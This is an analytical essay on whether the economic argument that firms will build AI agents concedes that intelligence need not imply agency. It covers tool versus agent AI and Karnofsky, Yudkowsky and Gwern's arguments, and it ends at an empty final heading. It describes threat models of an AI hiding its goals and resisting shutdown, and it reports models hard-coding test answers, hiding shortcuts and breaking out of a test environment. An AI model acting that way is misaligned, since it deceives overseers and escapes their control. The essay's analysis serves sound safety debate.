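# Does the economic-pressure reply concede that intelligence does not imply agency?

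## The claim about agency, the objection and the economic reply

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, without anybody intending it. One common version of the argument starts with the claim that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue goals. A very capable machine that pursues goals may come into conflict with people, and people might lose. Critics have long objected that being intelligent does not imply having goals. Defenders often answer with the economic-pressure reply, which is that companies and governments will build goal-pursuing machines anyway, for profit and for advantage over their rivals. People disagree about whether defenders who give this reply have abandoned the original claim and replaced it with a forecast about human behaviour.

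The later steps of the argument rest mostly on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different purposes would tend to share them. The standard example is staying switched on, and others are gaining resources and control over one's surroundings.

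In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe how a capable AI pursuing a goal could come into conflict with people, even without malice. An AI with any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. To be sure they couldn't, it would have to end its dependence on them and then remove their power to interfere. While it was weaker than they were, its best course would be to hide its goals.

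These later steps also have critics. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, even a power-seeking AI leads to catastrophe only on further premises, such as that it would succeed and that its success would disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds significant obstacles in both the informal and the formal arguments that a wide range of intelligent agents would push their aims that far. But both papers are about what agents would do. Bostrom's two theses likewise concern systems that already have final goals, and neither implies that an intelligent system must have any, so the opening step needs other support.

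### The objection that the definition does the work

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known form in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, accusing those who fear a robot uprising of confusing intelligence with motivation. He noted that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to carry off cattle. Intelligence and motivation occur together in humans, he argued, because natural selection produced both.

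A sharper version of the objection is that the goals in the argument come from the definition of intelligence. Suppose someone defines intelligence as skill in achieving goals. The claim that an intelligent machine pursues goals then follows, if it follows at all, from that definition, even though it looks like a discovery about machines. We can't learn what engineers will build from a definition.

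The natural test case is the definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and other experts, drew out the common features, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. Its intelligence is

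$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward that the rule π can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. No program can compute K exactly, so a practical test would have to approximate the formula.

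In this formula the environment gives the reward, so the goal is part of the test, which matters for the objection. Legg and Hutter put almost no restriction on the agent, which could be a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pressing buttons. In their own example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, no player can do better than the rule "always say one", yet it would be odd to say that the rule wants the money.

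A high score across a very large range of environments is harder to get, because the system has to work out what brings reward in each one and act accordingly. So the definition does build in a capacity to pursue whatever goal a situation supplies, but not a goal that the system carries from one situation to the next. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation and resources applies only if the system has a goal that lasts long enough for those things to be useful.

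Legg and Hutter noticed part of this gap. They allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", and set the case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a reasonable decision about what to measure, but it leaves goalless intelligence possible. Pinker starts from nearly the same definition of intelligence, "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he treats the goal as a standard that someone else uses to measure intelligence.

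Other definitions leave goals out. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes "the ability to solve hard problems" and the ability to process information properly in a complex environment. Legg and Hutter also describe a proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression, since compressing a text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well. When they wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, using their general knowledge, could manage about 1. A program that matched people would need to have learned a good deal about grammar and the world, though it would only ever have guessed the next character. If intelligence is defined in a way that leaves goals out, the claim that a very intelligent machine pursues goals is not true by definition and needs evidence.

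Legg and Hutter preferred their active measure because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They are probably right about success, but the critic argues that a spectator can still be very insightful.

The objection about agency is easy to confuse with a related one. In 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that the standard risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. It means general intelligence when the argument predicts superintelligent AI, and instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has, when the argument claims that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Häggström (2021) replied to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, but accepted that their formal version of the argument captures an important part of how researchers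 in the field think. Both objections concern a word that shifts its meaning, but Müller and Cannon's is about whether an intelligent system could have just any goal, while the objection about agency is that it might have none.

### Agents and tools

Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, and it comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues break it into three properties, also graded: affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They explain intelligence in terms of knowledge, learning and reasoning, without mentioning goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room ranks low on these capacities, and a driverless taxi ranks much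 higher. The program AlphaFold is not normally considered an agent, because all it does is predict protein structures.

None of these definitions requires a machine to want things as a person does. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a chess program shows agency when it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, regardless of whether it feels anything about winning. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) is about whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. On a behavioural definition, that depends on how well describing the system as goal-seeking predicts what it does, which is a narrower issue than the post's title suggests.

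Two kinds of system matter for the economic reply. Tool AI gives information or proposes plans and leaves the action to a person. Agent AI carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a route planner as his example when he proposed tool AI. It displays a route, and the driver can ignore it. A self-driving car is an agent. The passenger names a destination and the car does the driving, including, as Chai and Railton note, split-second decisions that leave no time to consult anybody. Both systems could use the same calculation to find the route. Systems between these two vary in autonomy, meaning how much they may do before a person must approve or can intervene. A car that asked before every change of lane would have a human in the loop, that is, a person who must approve each action.

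The same AI model can therefore be an agent in one setting and not in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a model that answers single prompts in one product and runs inside a continuing process of planning, action and feedback in another.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable an answer is and has no goals of its own. They warn that a user could still easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, letting other software carry out the answers, and feeding back the results.

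The line also blurs for question-answering systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, describes such a system as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. If it aims to make few prediction errors, it has an incentive to nudge its users towards questions with predictable answers. That incentive is a serious worry, but the word "agent" is riskier here. If every output counts as an action, nearly every program is an agent, and the opening step of the risk argument is again true by definition.

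### The reply, and three claims that sound alike

The economic-pressure reply is that even if a very intelligent system need not be an agent, people will build agents, so the danger remains. On this view, a system that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person, because people are slow and expensive, and whoever keeps them in the loop will lose ground to competitors who do not.

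Genewein and colleagues give almost exactly this reply. They grant that it is "theoretically possible to decouple high-level cognitive capability from agency", but they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents because there is economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. Legg and Hutter, who wrote goals into the best-known formal definition of intelligence, are both co-authors of the report, and they do not rely on that definition here. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same pressure, in the form of competition between companies and between countries, is selecting for AI that is more agentic and autonomous, and therefore more dangerous.

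"Powerful AI will be agentic" can express any of three claims, and they are easier to tell apart as conditional sentences.

- Conceptual claim: if a system is intelligent, then it has agency, because agency is part of what "intelligent" means.
- Technical claim: if developers build a very capable system by any practical method, then that system will have agency, whether or not anyone wants it to.
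- Adoption forecast: if people can build very capable AI, and agents bring their owners more money or power than tools do, then some people will choose to build, buy and deploy agents.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. An argument about meanings can settle the conceptual claim. The technical claim depends on what training produces, and the forecast depends on prices, rivalry, law and what customers will tolerate.

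Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares show how the conceptual and technical claims are compatible. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Steering puts goals into the definition, but they accept other definitions and argue separately that a pure predictor is out of reach. Predicting the physical world very well sometimes requires new theories, which require experiments, which in turn require planning and changes of course. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. If they are right, a company would end up building agents even if its customers wanted only forecasts.

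Chai and Railton reach a related view from the study of learning: a system that acts gets feedback on its expectations, so agency is part of how AI becomes more intelligent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states more bluntly that tools evolve towards agency because complex tasks require it. Bengio and colleagues dispute the technical claim, at least in its strong form. They argue that a language model that has only learned to imitate the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. It usually becomes so through later training on instructions and human feedback, which developers choose to do, though a suitable prompt can also make it pursue a goal. Whether capable tools are possible is an open question, and it matters a great deal to the economic reply, which is only needed if they are.

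### "All" and "some"

The conceptual claim is that every intelligent system has agency, so one intelligent system without agency would refute it. A sufficiently good predictor might be such a system. The adoption forecast is only that some actors will run powerful agents, so it would still be true if a thousand companies sold nothing but tools and one other company ran a powerful agent.

This makes the forecast much easier to satisfy. For illustration, if ten developers could each build a dangerous agent, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The chance that at least one would build the agent is therefore about 89 per cent, even though each developer would probably hold back.

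The forecast's weak point is its assumption that the ten decide independently. A law or treaty that bound all ten would link their decisions and could make the forecast fail, though no law could make the conceptual claim fail. Anyone who relies on the forecast must therefore take restrictions on agents seriously as a policy option, or explain why they would not hold.

The word "some" also leaves open what sort of agents people would build. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that economic pressure, training and coherence arguments all favour the same kind of goal-directedness, or that any of them favours the kind the catastrophe argument requires, a zealous drive to control everything. A firm that wants software to book its freight has a reason to buy an agent, but no obvious reason to buy one that would resist being switched off.

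### Three questions for each text

Whether the reply gives up the original claim depends on who makes the reply and what they said before. The three questions below illustrate this.

1. Did its author assert the conceptual claim?
2. Would the reply still be true if nobody chose to deploy agents?
3. Does the risk conclusion still follow once the premise is replaced, and how strongly?

Replacing a premise is a concession only if someone had asserted the old one. A writer who says that any sufficiently intelligent machine must have goals, hears the objection, and answers that companies will build agents anyway has replaced a claim about all intelligent systems with a forecast about some buyers and sellers, and should say so. A writer who spoke from the start about systems that plan and act, as Joseph Carlsmith does with the term "agentic planning" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*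 (2022), has no such claim to withdraw. A writer who answers "even if you are right about the word" may be granting the point only for the sake of argument, in which case they still hold the earlier claim and still need to defend it.

The second question separates the technical claim from the forecast by considering a world in which nobody deployed agents. If training produces agency regardless of what anyone wants, that world would still contain agents. If the reply is a claim about markets, it is false in that world. Deployment here includes use inside the company that made the system, so a laboratory that sold only tools but let agents run its own research would have deployed agents.

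As for the third, a catastrophe needs only one sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals, so an argument that moves from "all" to "some" can keep its conclusion. But that conclusion is now at most as probable as the forecast, and it also depends on answering doubts like Grace's about the kind of agent people would pay for.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that intelligence implies agency. They define intelligence without goals and propose to build a highly intelligent system that has none. Their argument from competition would fail if nobody chose to deploy agents, but their argument that current training methods can produce misaligned goals would partly survive, because a developer could end up with a system that has such goals before deciding what to do with it. Their conclusion about risk follows for systems that combine goals, intelligence and the means to act. They therefore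 recommend building a system without goals and press for global coordination, advice that would make little sense to anyone who believed that intelligence brings agency with it.

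## Tool AI: Karnofsky's proposal and Gwern's economic argument

Before Bengio and colleagues, others had proposed a very capable AI that advises people and leaves the acting to them. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early case in 2012, while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, and expected it to reshape the world to suit its goal. They wanted to work out beforehand how to give it a "Friendly" goal, one in reasonable harmony with what people want. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the Institute, objecting, among other things, that its staff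 had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky argued that the software does not act to maximize any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick anybody into taking a particular road.

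He then described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool's next instruction is to summarise that calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. An agent's next instruction is to execute A. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all modern software, programmers could write the calculation as a separate step and follow it with either instruction. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidates with a score beside each.

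Karnofsky concluded that a tool-AGI was possible and that "it ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also thought, though without great confidence, that intelligence consists of considering and scoring possible actions before carrying any of them out.

Karnofsky's objection included an early complaint that a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro put the disputed premise into the definition of AI. Supporters of the Institute had often referred him to the paper for the argument that an AGI would have certain goals. Omohundro writes in the introduction that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to say that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky was right, and the sentence is a plain example of the conceptual claim. Omohundro may only have been defining his subject,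 but in that case his conclusions apply to AIs that are agents and leave Karnofsky's question open.

Karnofsky had tried out the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's worries seriously. Their published correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) includes a sketch of the program. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from fixed data and scores that outcome against what the user wants. The last line reports the highest-scoring action.

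Tallinn worried that the last line was too easy to change, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly questioned the predictor and carried out its answers, creating a powerful agent. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably possible but doubted that people would do it. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Several companies have since spent heavily on self-driving cars that follow a route chosen by software.

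Tallinn also gave the economic-pressure reply, in a strategic form. If several groups had such tools, he argued, each would feel enormous pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because he thought the first reckless owner of such a tool could use its advice to take control of the world before any rival had time to respond. Near the end, Karnofsky judged that they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use such an AI. Tallinn preferred to talk in probabilities. He put less than 10 per cent on the combination he thought Karnofsky needed, in which the first AGI is a tool, has no side effects, and is never used to create another kind of AGI.

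By 2012 Karnofsky had a better answer to people who argued that teams would build agents to outrace each other. He replied that this argument, even if correct, had "very different implications" from the Institute's view. A programmer who launched an agent to win a race would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. The sensible response, he argued, would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. That remedy fits a forecast about what people will do much better than it fits the claim that every AGI must be an agent.

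### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered with four points in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), and economics plays only a small part in them.

Karnofsky had suggested that research on Friendliness would be of little use if AGI arrived as a tool. Yudkowsky began his reply by arguing that a planning tool and an agent would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a predictive model of the world and some way of locating the user within it, so much the same specialists would have to build either. This engineering claim is separate from the technical claim that practical methods produce agency, because a tool could need expert builders and still remain a tool.

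Yudkowsky next argued that tools have hidden dangers of their own. Karnofsky's sketch runs through all possible actions, which no program can do for a hard problem. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid people at problems like this would have to do much more than score a list of roads. It would have to do original research and write its own code.

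Reporting the answer is hard too. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, its users may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers could require explanations that users understand, but then the program selects its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how that could go wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

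This technical part of the reply is its strongest, and it doesn't depend on anybody's commercial choices. But it supports the claim that advice from a very capable tool could be dangerous, not that the tool would have goals of its own. The disease example requires a program that chooses its message by predicting what result the message will have. Such a program is close to the question-answering system that Genewein and colleagues describe as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. A program that displayed its plans by a fixed method would avoid this particular danger, though people might not understand the display.

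Karnofsky proposed such a program in the comments, using AIXI, Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. His program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it by a fixed method that served no goal. People would then inspect the printout, adjust the goal if the policy looked destructive, and carry out the policy themselves once it looked safe.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing readable to print. It predicts its own inputs by summing over a vast range of programs, which may not use concepts a person would recognise, and its plans are raw output signals. He also doubted that a program could describe the effects of a plan without information about which effects people care about. For example, a plan that frees up storage by overwriting everybody's music has so many consequences that a program would never finish listing them. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't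 think like a person either, yet its route map helps people understand its predictions. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support the comparison, and neither persuaded the other.

Yudkowsky came closest to forecasting adoption when he defended the Institute against the charge of negligence. He argued that Tool AI was not so obvious a solution that the Institute should have discussed it, since pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't settled on it either. He also disputed Karnofsky's evidence about software, saying that people think of programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they see. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars change the fuel mixture without the driver's, and trading programs place orders on a timescale of microseconds. Designers usually leave the human out, Yudkowsky wrote, because human advice "is either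 too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". This is a brief version of the economic-pressure reply, but he used it to rebut a generalisation about existing software and did not base his case for the danger of AI on it.

His last point was that judging proposals like Karnofsky's takes full-time specialists, as pricing financial options does. This is an argument for funding the Institute and doesn't bear on whether intelligence implies agency.

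None of this is the conceptual claim. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human planner that didn't improve itself. He came closer to that claim in an older essay that Karnofsky quoted, where he wrote that even an AI built only to answer questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". His reason was that good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so something has to steer the machine towards them. This is a technical argument, and his later definition of intelligence as prediction and steering grew from the same idea.

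Some readers made the economic argument more bluntly. Under a repost of Karnofsky's objection, one commenter listed automatic cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another thought agents were inevitable because people always end up building what they know they can build. Someone replied with the counterexample of the cobalt bomb, which no country had built as far as anyone could tell.

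### A tool whose best advice is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) with an argument that does not depend on markets. He imagined a tool AI asked to find the best plan for some goal, using only resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and might be able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, he argued, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan works better the smarter the AI is. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement under which the owner often consults the AI and always follows its advice.

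Karnofsky's definition allows a tool to recommend building an agent, because the tool reports whichever action scores highest, and building an agent is a possible action. But in Armstrong's argument, a person still has to carry out the plan, and if the plan is explicit, the owner can refuse. Armstrong added that the AI might conceal that its plan includes building an agent, depending on the preferences its makers had given it, but Karnofsky's tool has no preferences about what its reader does. The remaining risk is that the highest-scoring plan happens to be dangerous and nobody notices.

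Some commenters objected that a limited request should get a limited answer. If you tell a tool to make a million paperclips and stop, an agent that never stops would be a failure. One reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the suggesting but not the plan. Another participant, defending the argument, said it certainly worked in a toy example and the question was how far it generalised. That seems fair, since Armstrong showed that a tool's advice could lead to an agent, but not how often it would.

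### Gwern on the cost of waiting for people

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed the economic-pressure reply at much greater length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he published in 2016 and has since revised. He made two arguments against tool AI, one about economic value and the other about intelligence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Repeatedly speeding up one step of a process brings smaller and smaller gains, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program, better software can at most double the program's speed, and a rival without an overseer will beat it to every trade.

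The pressure to drop human review grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes of an AI's time and 6 minutes of human review. Dropping the review would save about 9 per cent of the total time, which many firms would think too little to justify the risk. If the AI becomes 20 times faster, its part takes 3 minutes and the total falls to 9. The reviewer works as fast as before, but a firm that keeps the review now takes three times as long as a firm that doesn't.

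In general, if the AI's part originally takes a minutes, review takes r minutes, and the AI becomes s times faster, the job with review takes longer than the job without it by a factor of

$$\frac{a/s+r}{a/s}=1+\frac{rs}{a}$$

In the example the factor is 1 + s/10, which is 1.1 at the start, 3 when the AI is 20 times faster and 11 when it is 100 times faster. The firm that keeps its reviewer can never take less than 6 minutes.

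The calculation is sound, but it measures delay, and delay matters much more in some businesses than in others. A trading firm loses the trade if it waits, while an engineering firm loses almost nothing by waiting 6 minutes for someone to check the design of a bridge. If the engineering firm has many designs to check, it can hire more reviewers, and each check then costs 6 minutes of wages however fast the AI becomes.

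Review also prevents losses. It is worth paying for when pL > c, where c is the cost of a review, p is the chance that it catches an error and L is what the error would have cost. If 6 minutes of review cost £6 and one review in a hundred catches an error that would have cost £1,000, the review saves £10 on average, so a sensible firm keeps it. If a better AI makes such errors once in a thousand tasks, the average saving drops to £1 and the review is no longer worth paying for. A faster AI therefore doesn't remove the human from work where errors are expensive unless it also becomes reliable or the firm ignores the losses.

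Firms can also compromise by reviewing only some tasks. In the example, reviewing one in ten would cut the average time from 9 minutes to 3.6. A system that acts without approval on the other nine is an agent by the definitions used here, so this kind of pressure can produce agents even if people still review some of the work.

Gwern saw that quality matters as well as speed, and his best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the human chose among the moves it suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games from around 2007. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess suits his argument because its rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result.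 It is much harder to show that the human has become a liability when nobody learns for years whether a decision was right.

His other cases involve different pressures. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, so as the programme grew, human control moved closer to rubber-stamping. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations and could lead users "toward a different state". The system only recommends videos and viewers still choose, but it has learned which recommendations change what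 viewers do, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Karnofsky's categories.

The examples rest on a claim about what customers want. Gwern wrote that people want to be at their destination without driving, not to get good advice about the route. That is true, but a taxi driver can get them there too. Customers will choose the AI agent only if it is cheaper or better, so this is still a claim about prices and quality.

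Gwern also wrote that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that hit many systems at once, such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he added that the pressure would always be there. Allowing that adoption could stop is a large concession, because it makes the economic argument an adoption forecast with exceptions. A reader can accept everything Gwern wrote about the pressure and still doubt that it will overcome these obstacles. Joseph Carlsmith later drew on the essay in a report that assigns a probability to such incentives.

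### Gwern on learning

Gwern thought more important his other argument, that agents would also be more intelligent than tools because a system that can act learns and reasons better. If so, anyone who used tools to be safe would also get worse answers.

He gave what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, and an agent that does this is a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents. If T is the set of things a tool could do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and J measures performance, then

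$$\max_{\pi\in A}J(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in T}J(\pi)$$

Here π is a way of behaving, and the formula means that the best behaviour in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile where it does. He also noted that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

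The proof's conditions matter more than the word "trivial" suggests, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers have to use whatever their training finds. The larger set also contains much worse behaviour. An agent that has to learn by experience when not to act may do serious damage before it learns, and J may not include that damage. Gwern wrote that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He also granted that the extra flexibility is harder to build and can need much more computation.

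Gwern therefore relied on a long survey of cases in which letting a system make choices had improved it. The gains can be very large. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the program tests random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests to get within about a degree. If it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs ten. Researchers call this active learning, and Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern.

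The melting-point program chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, so it has a little agency. But the risk argument depends on a kind of agency that requires a lasting goal and some power over whatever stands in its way. This program can only name a temperature. It has no use for more money and cannot stop anyone from turning it off. The systems in Gwern's survey vary greatly in this respect.

| What the system chooses | Example | What its choices can affect |
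|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to concentrate on, and for how long | Attention mechanisms in language models | The current calculation |
| Which examples to train on, and how much to adjust after each | Learned training schedules | The network during training |
| Which new data to ask for | A program that queries a search engine for useful videos | The services and people that supply data |
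| How to design another network | Automated search over designs on a large computing cluster | Computing time and money |
| What to do in an environment | AlphaGo playing Go against itself; adaptive experiments | Whatever the environment contains |

Most of the survey concerns the upper rows, where the choices improve learning but give the system almost no way to come into conflict with anybody. A system controls things that people want for other purposes only in the lower rows, and even there the potential for conflict depends heavily on the environment, which for AlphaGo was a Go board.

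Gwern would object that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system can do more when it can model and control more layers. That is probably right, and it gives developers a reason to keep extending a system's reach. But it doesn't follow that a system needs all the layers to learn well. For example, a company could let a program choose its own training examples without giving it a bank account.

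A company may also benefit from agency in a system it doesn't sell. For example, a program that searches for good network designs makes many choices, but it might produce an image classifier that only labels photographs. The product is then a tool, although the company used something more agentic to make it. Gwern's argument therefore gives a reason to expect agents inside laboratories even if customers want only tools.

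Karnofsky had considered part of this in 2012. One objection was that a tool must gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could work from fixed data or use a small set of safe actions chosen in advance. If it needed more data, it could explain to people what to collect and why. Developers could remove particular human checks once these had proved unnecessary. This approach is sensible, but it is also how a tool becomes an agent one step at a time, and the review-time calculation gives a company a reason to take each step.

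Gwern even called Google Maps a "secret agent". He assumed that Google constantly runs experiments on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the directions change the road conditions that the software measures. A company that tunes software for revenue can cause harm that no driver chose, such as filling towns with diverted traffic. But the goal belongs to the company, whose staff decide what the experiments measure. If the whole arrangement counts as an AI agent, so does most commercial software, and the word no longer distinguishes the systems that might resist being switched off.

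### Yudkowsky and Soares on tools in 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares in *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (2025), also in the supplement to their book. They combine a claim about training with one about business.

They argue that developers grow AIs rather than design them in detail, so nobody can make an AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one. Training rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that nobody catches. AIs tend to become "more driven" and behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. The main example they give is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. It sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

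They write that laboratories are trying to make AIs agentic because "it makes business sense". Users want agents, investors are excited about them, and the chief executive of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. They add that measurements by the evaluation group METR show exponential growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete.

The cheating is good evidence that developers don't get exactly the behaviour they ask for, but weaker evidence that capable systems become agents whether or not anyone wants them to. Anthropic, in a description Yudkowsky and Soares quote, places the cheating in "agentic coding environments", where developers had already given the model a task and the means to act. METR likewise measured systems that somebody had set to work on long tasks. This evidence doesn't show what would happen to a model whose developers wanted only an adviser.

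The claim about training also depends partly on the economic claim. Laboratories train models on long, practical tasks partly because agents sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training to make models more driven. If customers wanted only advice, laboratories would have less reason to train models this way. They would still have some reason, because persistence also helps with hard mathematics and science.

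### The three questions, for Yudkowsky and for Gwern

Yudkowsky did not claim in his exchange with Karnofsky that intelligence implies agency, so he was not retracting that claim when he made his economic remark. Omohundro did assert it in his definition, and Karnofsky's complaint is fair against that paper and anyone who relied on it. If nobody chose to deploy agents, most of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply would still be true, because a tool could still mislead its users and would still need expert builders. The 2025 claim about business would then be false, and the claim about training would be partly true.

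In 2012, Yudkowsky argued for the modest conclusion that tool AI needs safety specialists too, which follows from the difficulty of specifying and checking advice. The conclusion he and Soares defend in their book, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, requires systems with lasting goals. Their argument that training makes AIs driven is meant to show that AIs will have such goals. Shortcuts on programming tests give it some support, since they show that a model can pursue success by means its users would reject. But this behavior is far from a goal that persists across situations.

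Gwern's essay is closer to a pure case of the economic-pressure reply, and he didn't assert the conceptual claim that intelligence implies agency either. He assumed that tool AIs were possible and argued that agents would outcompete them. But he stretched the vocabulary by writing that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems" and treating every internal choice as an action, which nearly made any good learner an agent by definition. The economic argument doesn't need this broad usage, and the argument about learning is more convincing without it.

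If nobody deployed agents, Gwern's economic forecast would have failed, a possibility he acknowledged. His claim that agents learn better could still be true, but it would only be a reason to build them, and one nobody had acted on.

Gwern's argument about risk requires only that some people choose agents, and he wrote that some inevitably will. So tool AI is unlikely to last as a general safety policy without enforcement. Whether catastrophe follows depends on the kind of agents people choose. The trading programs, drones and chess engines in his examples are useful because they do a narrow job quickly and accurately, and none of them needs an open-ended goal to do it. His argument gives strong reason to expect systems that act without approval, but much weaker reason to expect systems that seek power.

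### The predictions in 2026

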